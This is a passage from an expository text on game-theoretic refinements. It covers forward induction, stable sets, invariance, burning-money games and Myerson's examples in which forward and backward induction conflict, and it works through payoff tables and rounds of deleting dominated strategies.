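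But staying out is stable. If player 2 plays L with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3, going in for U pays player 1 exactly 2, the same as staying out. If he reverses these probabilities, going in for D pays exactly 2. She would therefore sometimes be willing to use each plan, so neither can be deleted. Staying out also remains stable when player 1 makes mistakes. If she plays U by mistake too often for player 2 to remain willing to mix L and C, she can occasionally go in for D on purpose. If she plays D by mistake too often, she can do the same with U.

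Hillas and Kohlberg defend this result by arguing that if player 2 expected player 1 to stay out and then sees her enter, he can reasonably wonder whether she has chosen U or D. Van Damme would answer that only U belongs to an equilibrium that makes entering worthwhile for her. Hillas and Kohlberg have the better case if the question is what rational players can infer from entry alone, since entry does not show that both players are following the same equilibrium. Van Damme's claim was more modest in one respect, because he called staying out implausible but did not say that it would break down once everyone expected it.

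### Equivalent game trees

Kohlberg and Mertens also held that a solution should not depend on how the game tree is drawn. Two trees have the same reduced strategic form if they give the players the same strategies and payoffs, apart from strategies that duplicate others or mixtures of others. A solution is invariant if it is the same for all such trees.

Hillas and Kohlberg show how much follows from this in the outside-option game. They draw a second tree in which player 1 again begins by staying out or going in. Once in, she has a third action besides Up and Down, which they call X. With probability 3/4, X ends the game with the payoffs for staying out, and with probability 1/4 it has the effect of Up. Player 1 could have produced the same odds by randomising in the original game, so X adds nothing new, and the two trees have the same reduced strategic form. The subgame, however, is now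 this:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |
| X | 2.5, 4 | 1.5, 3.75 |

X strictly dominates Down. Without Down, Left is better for player 2 against both Up and X, and player 1's best reply to Left is Up. The subgame therefore has only one equilibrium, Up and Left, and subgame perfection alone requires player 1 to go in. Anyone who accepts both subgame perfection and invariance must reach the same conclusion about the original tree, and the argument doesn't use what player 1's entry reveals.

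The difference between the trees matters to someone who explains entry as a slip. In the second tree, a player who enters by accident can still recover most of her sure payoff by choosing X, so she would never choose Down. In the original tree, she loses the sure payoff once she enters, and Down is sensible if she expects Right. Invariance requires ignoring this difference. Man argues that anyone who rejects invariance should be able to name the change to the tree that affects the reasoning. Adding X after entry is a plausible candidate for anyone who thinks entry could be accidental.

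Hillas and Kohlberg ask which expectations would survive the players' own reasoning. They do not claim that real players would behave the same way in both trees.

### Relevant strategies

Stable sets have many properties besides forward induction. In *On Forward Induction*, Govindan and Wilson (2009) set out to define the principle by itself, for any finite game tree in which players never forget what they knew or did.

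Their definition uses information sets, which are groups of forks that the player who has to move cannot tell apart, such as the forks after Up and Down when player 2 has not seen which one player 1 chose. A sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson defined in 1982, gives each player a strategy and a belief about which fork play has reached in each information set. Every strategy must be optimal at every information set, given those beliefs. The beliefs must also be consistent, meaning they are the limit of beliefs calculated by the ordinary rules of probability when every move has some small chance of occurring.

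Philip Reny's weakly sequential equilibrium relaxes sequential equilibrium by requiring a player's strategy to be optimal only at information sets that the strategy itself does not rule out. If player 1's strategy is to stay out, what she would do after going in need not be optimal. That part of her strategy represents only the other players' prediction of her play.

Govindan and Wilson then define forward induction in two steps:

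1. A pure strategy is relevant for an outcome if some weakly sequential equilibrium has that outcome and the strategy is an optimal reply to it at every information set that the strategy does not rule out.
2. An outcome satisfies forward induction if at least one weakly sequential equilibrium leads to it in which players believe, at every information set that relevant strategies can reach, that the others are using only relevant strategies.

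In the outside-option game, the outcome in which player 1 stays out fails the test. In one weakly sequential equilibrium with this outcome, player 2 believes that Up has probability 4/5 after entry and chooses Left and Right with probability 1/2 each. Going in and playing Up then pays player 1 exactly 2, so that strategy is relevant, while going in and playing Down is irrelevant because it never pays more than 1. If player 1 goes in, player 2 must therefore be certain of Up and play Left, so player 1 would rather go in than stay out.

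The example also shows why Govindan and Wilson could not build on sequential equilibrium, which requires equilibrium play in the subgame. In any sequential equilibrium where player 1 stays out, player 2 plays Left with probability 0 or 1/5, so entering and playing Up gives player 1 at most 0.8. Neither of player 1's entry strategies would then be relevant, so the definition would not restrict player 2's beliefs after entry, and staying out would satisfy it.

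Govindan and Wilson's main theorem connects the definition with invariance. In a two-player game with generic payoffs, an outcome satisfies forward induction if every game with the same reduced strategic form has a sequential equilibrium with an equivalent outcome. Hillas and Kohlberg had noticed this pattern in every example they examined, and *On Forward Induction* (Wilson and Govindan, 2007), an earlier version of the work, presents the two-player theorem as a proof of Hillas and Kohlberg's conjecture. The theorem gives anyone who already accepts backward induction and invariance a reason to accept forward induction, but not someone who rejects invariance.

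Zheng (2017), in *Strong Forward Induction*, points out a gap in the 2009 definition. That definition restricts beliefs by comparing relevant strategies with irrelevant ones, but places no general restriction on dominated strategies, so a player may think a dominated strategy more likely than the strategy that dominates it. Zheng proposes a stronger version to close the gap.

Man had already changed the definition to exclude weakly dominated strategies from equilibrium and to make the result invariant. She starts from normal-form perfect equilibria, which are limits of near-equilibria in which every strategy has a small positive probability. She calls a strategy relevant if it is a best reply at every point in some such sequence converging to the outcome. Players must believe that relevant strategies are infinitely more likely than irrelevant ones. In the outside-option game, Up is again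 the only explanation of entry, so the outcome of staying out fails her test.

Both versions consider all the equilibria that lead to an outcome, so they include the uncertainty about off-path play that Man's argument depends on. The equilibrium in which player 2 is certain to play Right would pass if it were tested alone.

One can repeat Man's test by asking which strategies are relevant for the equilibria that survived the previous round. Man notes that each further round requires the players to share a more detailed plan, and she doesn't claim this is reasonable in every application. She proves that every stable set whose equilibria all have the same outcome contains an equilibrium that passes her test. Every finite game tree with generic payoffs therefore has at least one such equilibrium.

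Man's version is not equivalent to deleting strategies, because a very unlikely strategy, unlike a deleted one, still affects a choice between plans that are otherwise equally good. An equilibrium that passes her test survives if all players' irrelevant strategies are deleted at once, but may not survive if they are deleted in some other order.

### Deriving stability from axioms

In a more recent paper, Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, extend this line of argument to any finite number of players. They consider rules that select, for each finite game, one or more closed and connected sets of Nash equilibria, which they call solutions. They impose three axioms:

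1. Every solution must contain an equilibrium that satisfies a strong form of backward induction, called quasi-perfection. Each player's action must be part of an optimal continuation when the other players make small mistakes, leaving the player's own mistakes aside.
2. Adding weakly dominated strategies that are strategically irrelevant must leave the solutions unchanged.
3. Adding players whose strategies are irrelevant to the original players must also leave the solutions unchanged.

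They prove that, in game trees with perfect recall and generic payoffs, every solution selected by such a rule contains a stable set, so each solution has a single outcome, which must be stable. Stability here has Mertens's later, stricter meaning, which requires the equilibria of the altered games to form a connected set as the mistakes vary, and to meet a topological condition that prevents this set from collapsing. The original definition could select sets that violate backward induction. Mertens's definition corrects this and satisfies all three axioms, so the axioms are consistent.

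None of the axioms refers to inferences from past play, yet together they exclude staying out in the outside-option game. The theorem does not exclude everything that van Damme's criterion does. It requires whatever a rule selects to be stable, but staying out in van Damme's game is stable even in Mertens's sense, so the theorem leaves open whether a rule should select it.

Stronger versions of the two axioms about additions would settle that case. They allow a rule to select only from connected groups of equilibria with a nonzero index. The index is a whole number that measures how well a group survives small changes in payoffs. Hauk and Hurkens use the facts that the indices in any game add up to 1 and that an equilibrium in which each player would lose by switching has index 1. In van Damme's game, going in for U is such an equilibrium, so the equilibria in which player 1 stays out have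 index 0, and the stronger axioms exclude them. But if player 1's preferred equilibrium involves randomising, its index can be −1. The equilibria in which player 1 stays out then have index 2, and the stronger axioms allow them.

Govindan and Wilson prefer the weaker axioms because the index criterion does not rule out equilibria that use weakly dominated strategies. They call checking stability in an application "a forbidding task". They recommend first applying invariance, deletion of dominated strategies and forward induction, which may reduce the candidates to a few.

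### Strong belief in rationality

Strong rationalizability starts from the players' reasoning instead of an equilibrium. David Pearce introduced it in 1984 as extensive-form rationalizability. In 2002 Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi gave it a foundation in beliefs, which *Forward induction reasoning revisited* (Battigalli and Friedenberg, 2012) develops further. Each player has beliefs about the other's strategy and beliefs, at the start of the game and at each of her information sets. A player strongly believes something if she gives it probability 1 at every information set that does not contradict it.

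In the outside-option game, strong belief in player 1's rationality is what keeps player 2 from dismissing her entry as foolish.

To state the full assumption, let $R_i^1$ be all combinations of a strategy and beliefs at which player $i$ is rational, and write $SB_i(E)$ for the combinations at which $i$ strongly believes $E$. With $j$ as the other player, each further round is

$$R_i^{m+1} = R_i^m \cap SB_i(R_j^m).$$

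Players who satisfy every round attribute to their opponents the highest level of rationality consistent with the moves they have observed. In the outside-option game, the first round eliminates going in and then playing Down, the second eliminates Right, and the third eliminates staying out, which matches the three steps of the informal argument.

This calculation assumes that the players consider every possible belief. Battigalli and Friedenberg show that if they don't, player 1 may stay out. Suppose everyone in a society takes it for granted that player 2 will play Right to get his own favourite outcome. Player 1 then has no reason to go in. If she does, her move doesn't fit any rational player 1 that player 2 considers possible, so his strong belief in her rationality no longer restricts what he expects. He may then expect Down and play Right, as everyone expected. Every player in this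 society can still satisfy the assumption at every round.

Allowing more possible beliefs can therefore exclude more behaviour. Once player 2 thinks it possible that player 1 expects Left, he has a rational explanation for her entry and must adopt it. Battigalli and Friedenberg describe all the predictions that common strong belief in rationality allows under some set of possible beliefs. Each prediction is a set of strategies for the two players. Every strategy in it must be optimal under some beliefs in which the player strongly believes that the other's strategy is also in the set, and every other strategy that is optimal under those beliefs must belong to the set too. The outside-option game has three such sets. Player 1 enters and plays Up in one, and stays out in the other two. The usual forward induction result therefore fits strangers who rule out no beliefs better than it fits people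 who share a firm convention.

When the analysis does not start from an equilibrium, players can also explain an unexpected move in more ways. In van Damme's game of strong and weak choices, player 2's deviation was informative because everyone knew he had expected player 1 to be strong. Under strong rationalizability, player 1 can suppose that he expected her to be weak and was wrong. He may then be weak in the second round, so she does not have to give way. The outcome in which he gives way twice therefore survives strong rationalizability, although it is not stable.

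None of the five definitions supports the exclusion that rests on coordination alone, which arose in Myerson's version of the outside-option game when staying out was worth between 15/8 and 3 to player 1. Van Damme's criterion does not apply there because two equilibria of the subgame give her more than the option. The other definitions exclude nothing because each way of going in is a best reply to some belief that also makes staying out optimal. For example, if the option is worth 2.5, going in and playing $x_1$ also yields 2.5 when she gives $x_2$ a probability of 1/2, and going in and playing $y_1$ does when she gives $x_2$ a probability of 1/6.

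## Burning money and Myerson's assessment

In the outside-option game, player 1 can turn down a sure payoff. Eric van Damme found that she can do just as well if she instead has only the option to lower her own payoff, which game theorists call burning money. His example appeared in 1989 in *Stable Equilibria and Forward Induction*, and Myerson works through a version of it in the forward induction section of *Game Theory*.

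### The game and its five rounds of deletion

Two players are about to play a Battle of the Sexes, the usual name for a game in which both want to coordinate but each prefers a different way of doing it:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Before they play, player 1 may burn one unit of her payoff. Player 2 sees whether she has done so, and then both choose their actions simultaneously. Burning lowers each of player 1's later payoffs by 1 and leaves player 2's unchanged, so it is hard to see at first why the option should matter.

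Subgame perfection does not narrow the outcome much here. The Battle of the Sexes has two equilibria in pure strategies and a third in which both players randomise and expect 3/4 each. Any of the three can follow burning and any can follow not burning, so there are nine subgame perfect equilibria. In two of them, player 1 burns the unit because she expects Up and Left if she does and one of the other two equilibria if she doesn't, and she gets 2. In the other seven, she keeps the unit and gets 3, 1 or 3/4.

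To apply repeated deletion, we list the players' plans in the table below. Player 2's plan LR means "Left if player 1 burns, Right if she doesn't", and player 2's other plans follow the same pattern. Player 1's plans leave out what she would have done if she had made the other choice about burning.

| | LL | LR | RL | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn, Up | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Burn, Down | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
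| Keep, Up | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Keep, Down | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

The deletions run as follows:

1. "Burn, Down" goes. It never pays more than 0, and player 1 can secure an expected 3/4 by keeping her money and playing Up with probability 1/4.
2. RL and RR go. If player 1 burns, she now plays Up, so player 2 should answer burning with Left. LL does at least as well as RL in every remaining row and better if she burns, and LR compares in the same way with RR.
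3. "Keep, Down" goes. It pays at most 1, while "Burn, Up" now pays a certain 2.
4. LR goes. Player 1 plays Up in both of the remaining rows, so player 2 should choose Left when she keeps her money as well.
5. "Burn, Up" goes, because it pays 2 and "Keep, Up" pays 3.

Player 1 therefore burns nothing, but gets her favourite outcome because she could have burned money. If only player 2 could burn money, the same steps would give him the payoff of 3.

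The five rounds amount to the outside-option argument applied twice. In the first application, burning corresponds to entering the game, and the outside option is the 3/4 that player 1 can secure by keeping her money. Once player 2 draws the right conclusion from burning, burning gives player 1 a sure 2. In the second application, that 2 is the outside option, and keeping her money means turning it down to play a game in which only (Up, Left) pays her more.

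The sum player 1 can burn must be between 1/4 and 2. If it were less than 1/4, she could burn it, play Down and still hope for more than 3/4, so burning it would not show that she intends to play Up. If it were more than 2, burning it would leave her with less than 1 even when it worked, and player 2 could not rule out "Keep, Down".

### How general the effect is

Ben-Porath and Dekel (1992), in *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice*, arrived at the idea independently and proved a general result. It covers any two-player game with finitely many strategies in which player 1 likes one outcome best and player 2 would lose by switching away from it. Before the game, player 1 can burn any multiple of some small sum. If that sum is smaller than the gap between her best and next-best payoffs, only her favourite outcome survives repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies,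 and she burns nothing. In the proof, they delete all of a player's weakly dominated strategies whenever they delete any, so the result doesn't depend on a choice of deletion order. They add that the result also holds for Kohlberg and Mertens's stable sets.

The small steps are necessary. In one of their examples, both players get 90 from Up and Left, 72 from Down and Right, and nothing otherwise. Player 1 can secure 40 by randomising. If she can burn only one fixed sum, doing so signals Up only if burning it and playing Down would pay her no more than 40, so the sum must be at least 32. But burning 32 leaves her with at most 58, less than the 72 she might hope for by keeping her money and playing Down, so the argument goes no further.

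Suppose she can burn any multiple of 10. Burning 40 and playing Down would pay at most 32, so burning 40 shows that she will play Up and is worth 50 to her. Burning 30 and playing Down would pay at most 42, which is less than 50, so burning 30 also shows that she will play Up and is worth 60. The same reasoning applies to burning 20, then 10, then nothing. The deletion procedure takes eleven rounds to reach this outcome, which both players preferred from the start.

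The effect can disappear when players have infinitely many strategies. Suppose each player names a number between 0 and 1, and both receive that number if they match and nothing if they don't. If player 1 burns half a unit, player 2 can infer only that player 1 will name a number above a half, so a range of equilibria remains possible.

Ben-Porath and Dekel point out that every model of costly signalling contains an option to burn money. In Michael Spence's model of the labour market, able workers buy education that does not make them more productive, to show that they are able. Ben-Porath and Dekel add a stage in which the firm and the worker bargain by each naming a wage. An able worker is worth 2 to the firm and a less able one is worth 1. Under their forward-induction test, the less able worker buys no education and the able one buys a single unit. They are paid 0.9 and 1.9 respectively,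 the highest available wages below their value to the firm. Either could have bought a little more education, which would have made sense only for a worker about to insist on a high wage, and the firm has to take that into account.

### What player 2 learns when nothing burns

Ben-Porath and Dekel admit that "signal" is not quite the right word, since player 1 spends nothing. Player 2 deduces what player 1 will do from the fact that she could have burned money but didn't. Most of the doubts about the result concern this deduction.

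The burning-money prediction requires a lot of reasoning. Player 1 has to believe that player 2 has worked out that she knows how he would have interpreted a burned unit. This takes five rounds of deletion, compared with three in the outside-option game. *How burning money requires a lot of rationality to be effective* (2012) makes the point in its title. Suppose player 2 completes only the first two rounds. He answers burning with Left, but infers nothing from her keeping her money and may well play Right. If player 1 suspects he will play Right, she should burn the unit and get 2, because keeping it would get her only 1. So the striking part of the prediction, that she burns nothing, depends on the last rounds, which people are least likely to reach.

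The reasoning is also somewhat circular. In the second round, player 2 discards Right as an answer to burning because it would lower his payoff if she burned. By the fifth round he is sure that she won't burn, so planning to answer with Right wouldn't lower his expected payoff. But if he might answer with Right, burning no longer guarantees her 2, and the third round is no longer justified. Hillas and Samet (2014) trace awareness of the difficulty of justifying this kind of deletion to textbooks including Myerson's, and propose a corrected procedure. Cubitt and Sugden have another, which deletes more than strict dominance does but avoids the conceptual problems of weak dominance.

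One defense of the second round is that player 2 never fully rules out burning, and that if it happened he would still look for the most rational explanation. Strong rationalizability rests on this assumption. If player 1 burns a unit, which the theory itself says she has no good reason to do, player 2 must believe that she is rational enough to play Up but failed to follow the rest of the argument. He might just as easily decide that she is confused.

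Doubts about payoffs weaken the argument in a similar way. The cautious procedure from Dekel and Fudenberg's *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty* (1990), which deletes only strictly dominated strategies after the first round, removes "Burn, Down" and then stops. RL and RR do worse than the strategies that dominate them only if player 1 burns, so they are weakly but not strictly dominated and cannot be removed. Player 1 may still burn or not, and if she doesn't, every outcome in the original table remains possible.

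Shimoji (2002), in *On forward induction in money-burning games*, proved that repeated weak deletion and strong rationalizability select the same single outcome in a class of such games, so the result is not peculiar to the deletion procedure. Someone who finds the outcome absurd must therefore also object to strong belief in rationality and, given Ben-Porath and Dekel's remark about stability, to stable sets.

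Others find the burning-money result much less absurd. Hammond (1991), in *Aspects of Rationalizable Behaviour*, asks whether it is more surprising than Schelling's house buyer, who gets a lower price by betting a third party that he won't pay more. Hammond grants that the bet changes the buyer's payoffs directly, while an unused option to burn can only change beliefs. That is a large concession, because Schelling's seller needs only to understand the bet, while player 2 has to reconstruct an argument about something that didn't happen and trust that player 1 has followed the same argument.

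Hammond also sees a wider difficulty with any theory in which forgone opportunities matter. A model starts with the first move the theorist chose to include, but the players had opportunities before that, and some of those they passed up may affect what they expect now. Every game is presumably part of a larger one. If an unused chance to burn a unit can decide the outcome, then leaving it out of the model is a serious omission, and almost everyone has something they could burn. Ben-Porath and Dekel cite Ariel Rubinstein's observation that people see some costly signals, including burning money, as irrelevant to the game. This may limit the problem, because if player 2 sees burning money that way, he learns nothing from player 1's decision not to do it.

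### When both players can burn

Ben-Porath and Dekel's own main concern is that player 2 can usually burn money too. They find that if both players can burn money, one after the other, the advantage goes to the one who can burn last. Burning money doesn't commit player 1 to Up, because she can still base her choice on whether player 2 burns. Player 2 is then in the position player 1 had when only she could burn, and he gets his favourite outcome.

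The option to burn money can also reverse the ordinary outside-option argument. In one version, staying out pays player 1 a sure 2, and going in leads to a Battle of the Sexes paying (5, 1) or (1, 5). Without burning, she goes in and they play Up and Left, which pays (5, 1). If player 2 can burn 2 units after she goes in, her entry still indicates that she means to play Up if he doesn't burn. But if he does burn, he must be aiming at the outcome that pays him 5, since no other outcome would cover the expense, and her best answer is Down. He therefore burns, because he nets 3 by doing so and would get only 1 otherwise. She expects to get 1 if she goes in, so she stays out and takes 2.

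If the players can burn money simultaneously, the option may not help them even when they prefer the same outcome. In another of Ben-Porath and Dekel's games, each player gets 9 if both cooperate and 6 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 7. Each may first burn 1.5. Repeated deletion removes only one plan for each player, which is to burn and then refuse to cooperate whatever the other has done. The outcome in which both burn, neither cooperates, and each gets 4.5 survives. A player can reasonably arrive there by believing that cooperation will follow if and only if she alone burns.

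Hammond discusses a game from Dekel and Fudenberg in which two forgone options support conflicting inferences, though no money is burned. Player 1 can end the game at once with 1.5 for each player. If she passes, player 2 can end it with 2 for each. If he also passes, they play the Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of (3, 1) and (1, 3). By passing, she indicates that she expects more than 1.5, which only Up and Left can give her. By passing, he indicates that he expects more than 2, which only Down and Right can give him, so they cannot both be right. Repeated deletion resolves the conflict in his favour because he is the last to move before the final stage, so player 1 takes the 1.5 at the start.

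Dekel and Fudenberg object that if player 2 accepts this solution and then gets to move, he has to conclude that "something basic has changed". It would then be reasonable for him to take the 2, and for player 1 to pass in the hope that he does. Hammond still thinks that taking the 1.5 makes the most sense, but that if the players did reach the final stage, they could well end up at Up and Right, where both get nothing.

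Ben-Porath and Dekel conclude that a player can signal what kind of person she is much more reliably than what she is going to do. An employer has no use for a counter-signal against a worker's ability, because the worker can't change it. But player 1 would change her intention to play Up if she came to expect Right.

### Myerson's verdict on forward induction and other refinements

Myerson sees merit in forward induction. Under it, players look for a rational explanation of a surprising move, whereas other refinements treat the move as a mistake, and in some examples the results are striking. But he also recognises that the burning game's result can count against the theory behind it. A reader who finds it incredible that an unused option should decide the outcome may take the example as a reason to distrust repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies, rather than as a discovery about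 the Battle of the Sexes.

In the conclusions of his fifth chapter, Myerson lists criteria for judging any proposed refinement. Every game should have at least one solution of the proposed kind, and the solutions should stay the same when the game is described differently in a way that shouldn't matter. The concept should exclude the equilibria that seem unreasonable and keep the ones that seem reasonable. Its own logic should also oblige us to accept it as part of what rationality means. In Myerson's judgment, no concept proposed so far meets all of these criteria.

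Stable sets do well on the first two questions, since every finite game has one and redrawing the tree does not change them. The burning game casts doubt on whether they keep the reasonable equilibria. Suppose that two people have always settled on Down and Right. One day they find that player 1 could burn a unit first, and she doesn't. It is hard to call them unreasonable if they carry on as before, yet stability, repeated deletion and strong rationalizability all exclude it. Van Damme warned that anyone who accepts stable equilibrium may have to change a large part of noncooperative game theory in an essential way.

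The blog post *Refinements and Selection* (2005) summarises Myerson's distinction between refining the equilibrium concept and selecting an equilibrium. A refinement is meant to describe more accurately how rational and intelligent people behave. Even a perfect one might leave several equilibria in a game like the Battle of the Sexes. A selection criterion is any objective standard, such as fairness or efficiency, that is defined from the structure of the game and that players could use to settle on the equilibrium everyone expects. Myerson counts theories of cheap talk, which is communication with no direct effect on payoffs, as selection. They assume that the players share a rich natural language, and rational people outside the right cultural setting might not reach the equilibrium these theories select.

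Forward induction appears to be a refinement because it relies only on rationality and the payoffs. That claim is fairly convincing when player 1 has turned down a sure 4 and only one action could give her at least that much. It is weaker in the burning game, where player 1 gives up nothing and player 2 has to treat her unused option to burn money as relevant. If Rubinstein is right that people often don't, the players need a shared habit of interpreting unused options before the argument can start, and that looks more like selection.

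Testing an equilibrium and selecting one are not sharply separate jobs. As van Damme observes, Nash's argument for his equilibrium supposes that the theory's recommendation is unique, which seems to require selection as well as testing. In a published discussion of papers by van Damme and Kenneth Binmore, Dekel argues that if theorists can't tell which equilibrium is right, it isn't clear how the players could, and that whatever does help the players to know may belong in the description of the game. Dekel would hold economists as responsible for their choice of solution concept as for their other modelling assumptions, and doubts that any one approach will suit every environment. On this view, a theorist who uses the burning argument would have to explain why these particular players see the option to burn money as relevant, why only one of them has it, and why each trusts the other to follow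 five rounds of reasoning.

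## When forward and backward induction disagree

In most of the games so far, forward induction selected among equilibria that backward induction allowed. Myerson's *Game Theory* also has an example in which backward induction leaves only one equilibrium, and forward induction implies that one of the players should do the opposite of what that equilibrium prescribes.

### Myerson's example

Player 1 either stops or continues. If she continues, player 2 either stops or continues. If both continue, they choose simultaneously, she between Top and Bottom and he between Left and Right:

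| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 1, 8 |

Player 1 gets $v$ if either player stops, where $v$ is between 1 and 9. If player 2 stops, he gets $w$, where $w$ is between 1 and 8. If player 1 stops at once, player 2 gets $u$, which doesn't affect the argument because player 2 then has no move.

The simultaneous stage has only one equilibrium, (Bottom, Right), with payoffs (1, 8). Player 2 prefers Right whatever player 1 does, since it gives him 1 instead of 0 against Top and 8 instead of 0 against Bottom. Player 1's best reply to Right is Bottom. By backward induction, player 2 should continue, because 8 is more than $w$. Player 1 would then end up with 1, so she should stop and take $v$.

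Suppose she continues anyway. If she plans to play Bottom, she can't get more than $v$ and may get only 1. Only Top, which might give her 9, could make continuing worthwhile. Against Top, player 2 gets at most 1 by continuing, so under forward induction he should stop and take $w$.

This inference is stranger than the one in the outside-option game. In that game, player 2 could think that player 1 was rational and expected him to be rational too. Here she can get 9 only if he plays Left, which he never has a reason to do. To explain her move as a deliberate attempt to gain, he has to suppose that she thinks he may be irrational.

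### Two orders of deletion

The conflict also appears in the table of complete plans:

| | Stop | Continue, Left | Continue, Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | $v$, $u$ | $v$, $u$ | $v$, $u$ |
| Continue, Top | $v$, $w$ | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Continue, Bottom | $v$, $w$ | 1, 0 | 1, 8 |

One order of deleting weakly dominated plans follows backward induction:

1. Delete "Continue, Left", because "Continue, Right" is at least as good for player 2 and sometimes better.
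2. Delete "Continue, Top". Without Left, "Continue, Bottom" is better for player 1 whenever player 2 continues.
3. Delete player 2's "Stop". If player 1 continues, she now plays Bottom, and he gets 8 by continuing.
4. Delete "Continue, Bottom", which now pays 1 instead of $v$.

This leaves the subgame perfect equilibrium, in which player 1 stops and player 2 would have continued and played Right.

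The other order begins with forward induction:

1. Delete "Continue, Bottom", because "Stop" is at least as good for player 1 and better if player 2 continues.
2. Delete both of player 2's plans to continue. Against Top they pay him 0 and 1, and stopping pays him $w$.

The deletions end there, because player 1 gets $v$ whether she stops or he does. Two pure-strategy equilibria remain. In one, she stops at once, and he would have stopped if she had continued. In the other, she continues, intending to play Top, and he stops. Both are Nash equilibria of the whole game, but neither is subgame perfect.

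Deleting every weakly dominated plan in each round removes "Continue, Bottom" and "Continue, Left" in the first round, and "Continue, Top" and "Continue, Right" in the second. Player 1 then stops, as under backward induction, but player 2 plans to stop, as under forward induction.

### How much depends on the tie

Player 1 gets $v$ at both stops, and this tie matters. The table below shows what player 2 should do after player 1 continues, depending on her payoff if he then stops. In every case, player 1 stops immediately.

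| Player 1's payoff if player 2 stops | Backward induction | Deleting all weakly dominated plans in each round | Strong rationalizability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $v$ | Continue | Stop | Stop |
| Exactly $v$ | Continue | Stop | Continue |
| More than $v$ | Continue | Continue | Continue |

If player 1 gets more than $v$ when player 2 stops, the conflict disappears. She may have continued because she hoped he would stop, whether she planned to play Top or Bottom, so he can no longer infer Top. If she gets less than $v$ when he stops, continuing and then playing Bottom is worse for her than stopping, whatever he does, so he can infer Top without assuming anything about ties.

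With an exact tie, the answer depends on whether player 1 may be completely certain that player 2 will stop. If she is certain of this, she loses nothing by continuing and planning to play Bottom. Strong rationalizability allows such certainty, so Bottom survives the first round. In the next round, she must expect a rational player 2 to play Right, which removes Top, so player 2 should continue. Weak deletion gives the opposite result because under it player 1 assigns at least a small probability to each of player 2's plans, which makes planning to play Bottom a mistake.

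### Is continuing a credible signal?

Bicchieri and Schulte (1996), in *Common Reasoning About Admissibility*, argue that such conflicts arise only when theorists let players send signals that nobody should believe. They discuss a game of Kohlberg's that closely resembles the one in which Hammond found two conflicting inferences. Player 2 can end the game with 2 for himself and nothing for player 1. If he passes, player 1 can end it with 2 for herself and nothing for him. If she passes too, they play a Battle of the Sexes that pays (4, 1) at (Top, Left) and (1, 4) at (Bottom, Right).

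As in the game Hammond discussed, the two passes suggest incompatible plans, Top for her and Right for him.

Bicchieri and Schulte resolve the disagreement by defining when a signal is credible. A move signals the later plans that are consistent with it and are not weakly dominated from that point in the game onwards. The signal is credible if at least one of those plans survives when everyone repeatedly deletes all weakly dominated plans. In Kohlberg's game, passing and then playing Bottom gives player 1 at most 1, and passing and then playing Left gives player 2 at most 1. Both plans are deleted in the first round. If both players passed, they could then only play Top and Right, which gives both nothing, so neither should pass. Neither signal is credible, and player 2 takes his 2 at the start.

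In Myerson's example, continuing signals that player 1 will play Top. Under their definition this signal isn't credible, because Top is deleted in the second round. Oddly, the same deletions leave player 2 planning to stop, which makes sense only if he expects player 1 to play Top. The signal's lack of credibility explains why player 1 shouldn't continue, but it doesn't restore the choice that backward induction prescribes for player 2.

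Bicchieri and Schulte compare credible signals with Selten's credible threats, but an empty threat concerns a move still to come, whereas player 1 has already sent a non-credible signal by the time player 2 has to interpret it. Player 2 then knows that at least one of the assumptions behind the deletions has failed, but he cannot tell from the definition which one to give up.

Their procedure also depends on requiring players to start by assigning positive probability to each of the others' strategies. Without that requirement, player 1 could choose a weakly dominated plan. The assumption may be reasonable for careful people, but in Myerson's tied example it determines what player 2 does.

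### Reconciling the two through invariance

Hillas and Kohlberg see the two principles as closely related, since backward induction assumes rational choices in the future and forward induction assumes rational choices in the past. If a player has not seen a choice, it is hard to explain why it should matter whether that choice came before or after hers. This is part of their case for invariance, the requirement that a solution not depend on how the game tree is drawn.

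Their method of adding a redundant action also works on Myerson's example. With $v = 4$, we can redraw the tree so that after player 1 continues, player 2 picks one of his three plans while player 1 picks Top, Bottom or a new action X. If she picks X, a fair coin toss determines whether the players get the payoffs from her stopping at once or the game proceeds as if she had picked Top. She could have tossed the coin herself at the start to choose between stopping and continuing with Top, so adding X doesn't change the reduced strategic form.

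If player 2 stops, player 1 gets 4 from either X or Bottom. If he continues with Right, she gets 2 on average from X and 1 from Bottom. If he continues with Left, she gets 6.5 from X and 1 from Bottom. So if there is any chance that he will continue, she avoids Bottom, and he then does better to stop. He therefore stops in every equilibrium of the new subgame.

Subgame perfection alone now gives the forward-induction advice, although in the original tree it gives the opposite. Anyone who accepts both subgame perfection and invariance must therefore accept a solution that contains both kinds of equilibrium. Kohlberg and Mertens's stability delivers one. The game's only stable set consists of the equilibrium left by the backward order of deletion and the two left by the forward order. Each is needed for some pattern of mistakes:

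- If player 1's accidental continuations usually lead to Bottom and player 2's accidental ones to Right, he should continue and she should stop.
- If hers usually lead to Top and his to Right, both should stop.
- If hers usually lead to Top and his to Left, she should continue, hoping for the 9, and he should stop.

Hillas and Kohlberg reach a similar conclusion from a game by Mertens in which the players move one at a time. Player 1 can end the game with payoffs (0, 0). Otherwise, player 2 can end it with (0, 0) or (1, −1), or hand the move back. Player 1 can then end it with (−2, −1), or let player 2 choose between (−1, 1) and (−3, 0). By backward induction, player 2 would choose (−1, 1) at the last move, and player 1 would let that happen, so player 2 would hand the move back. Player 1 would therefore lose 1 by continuing, so she ends the game at once.

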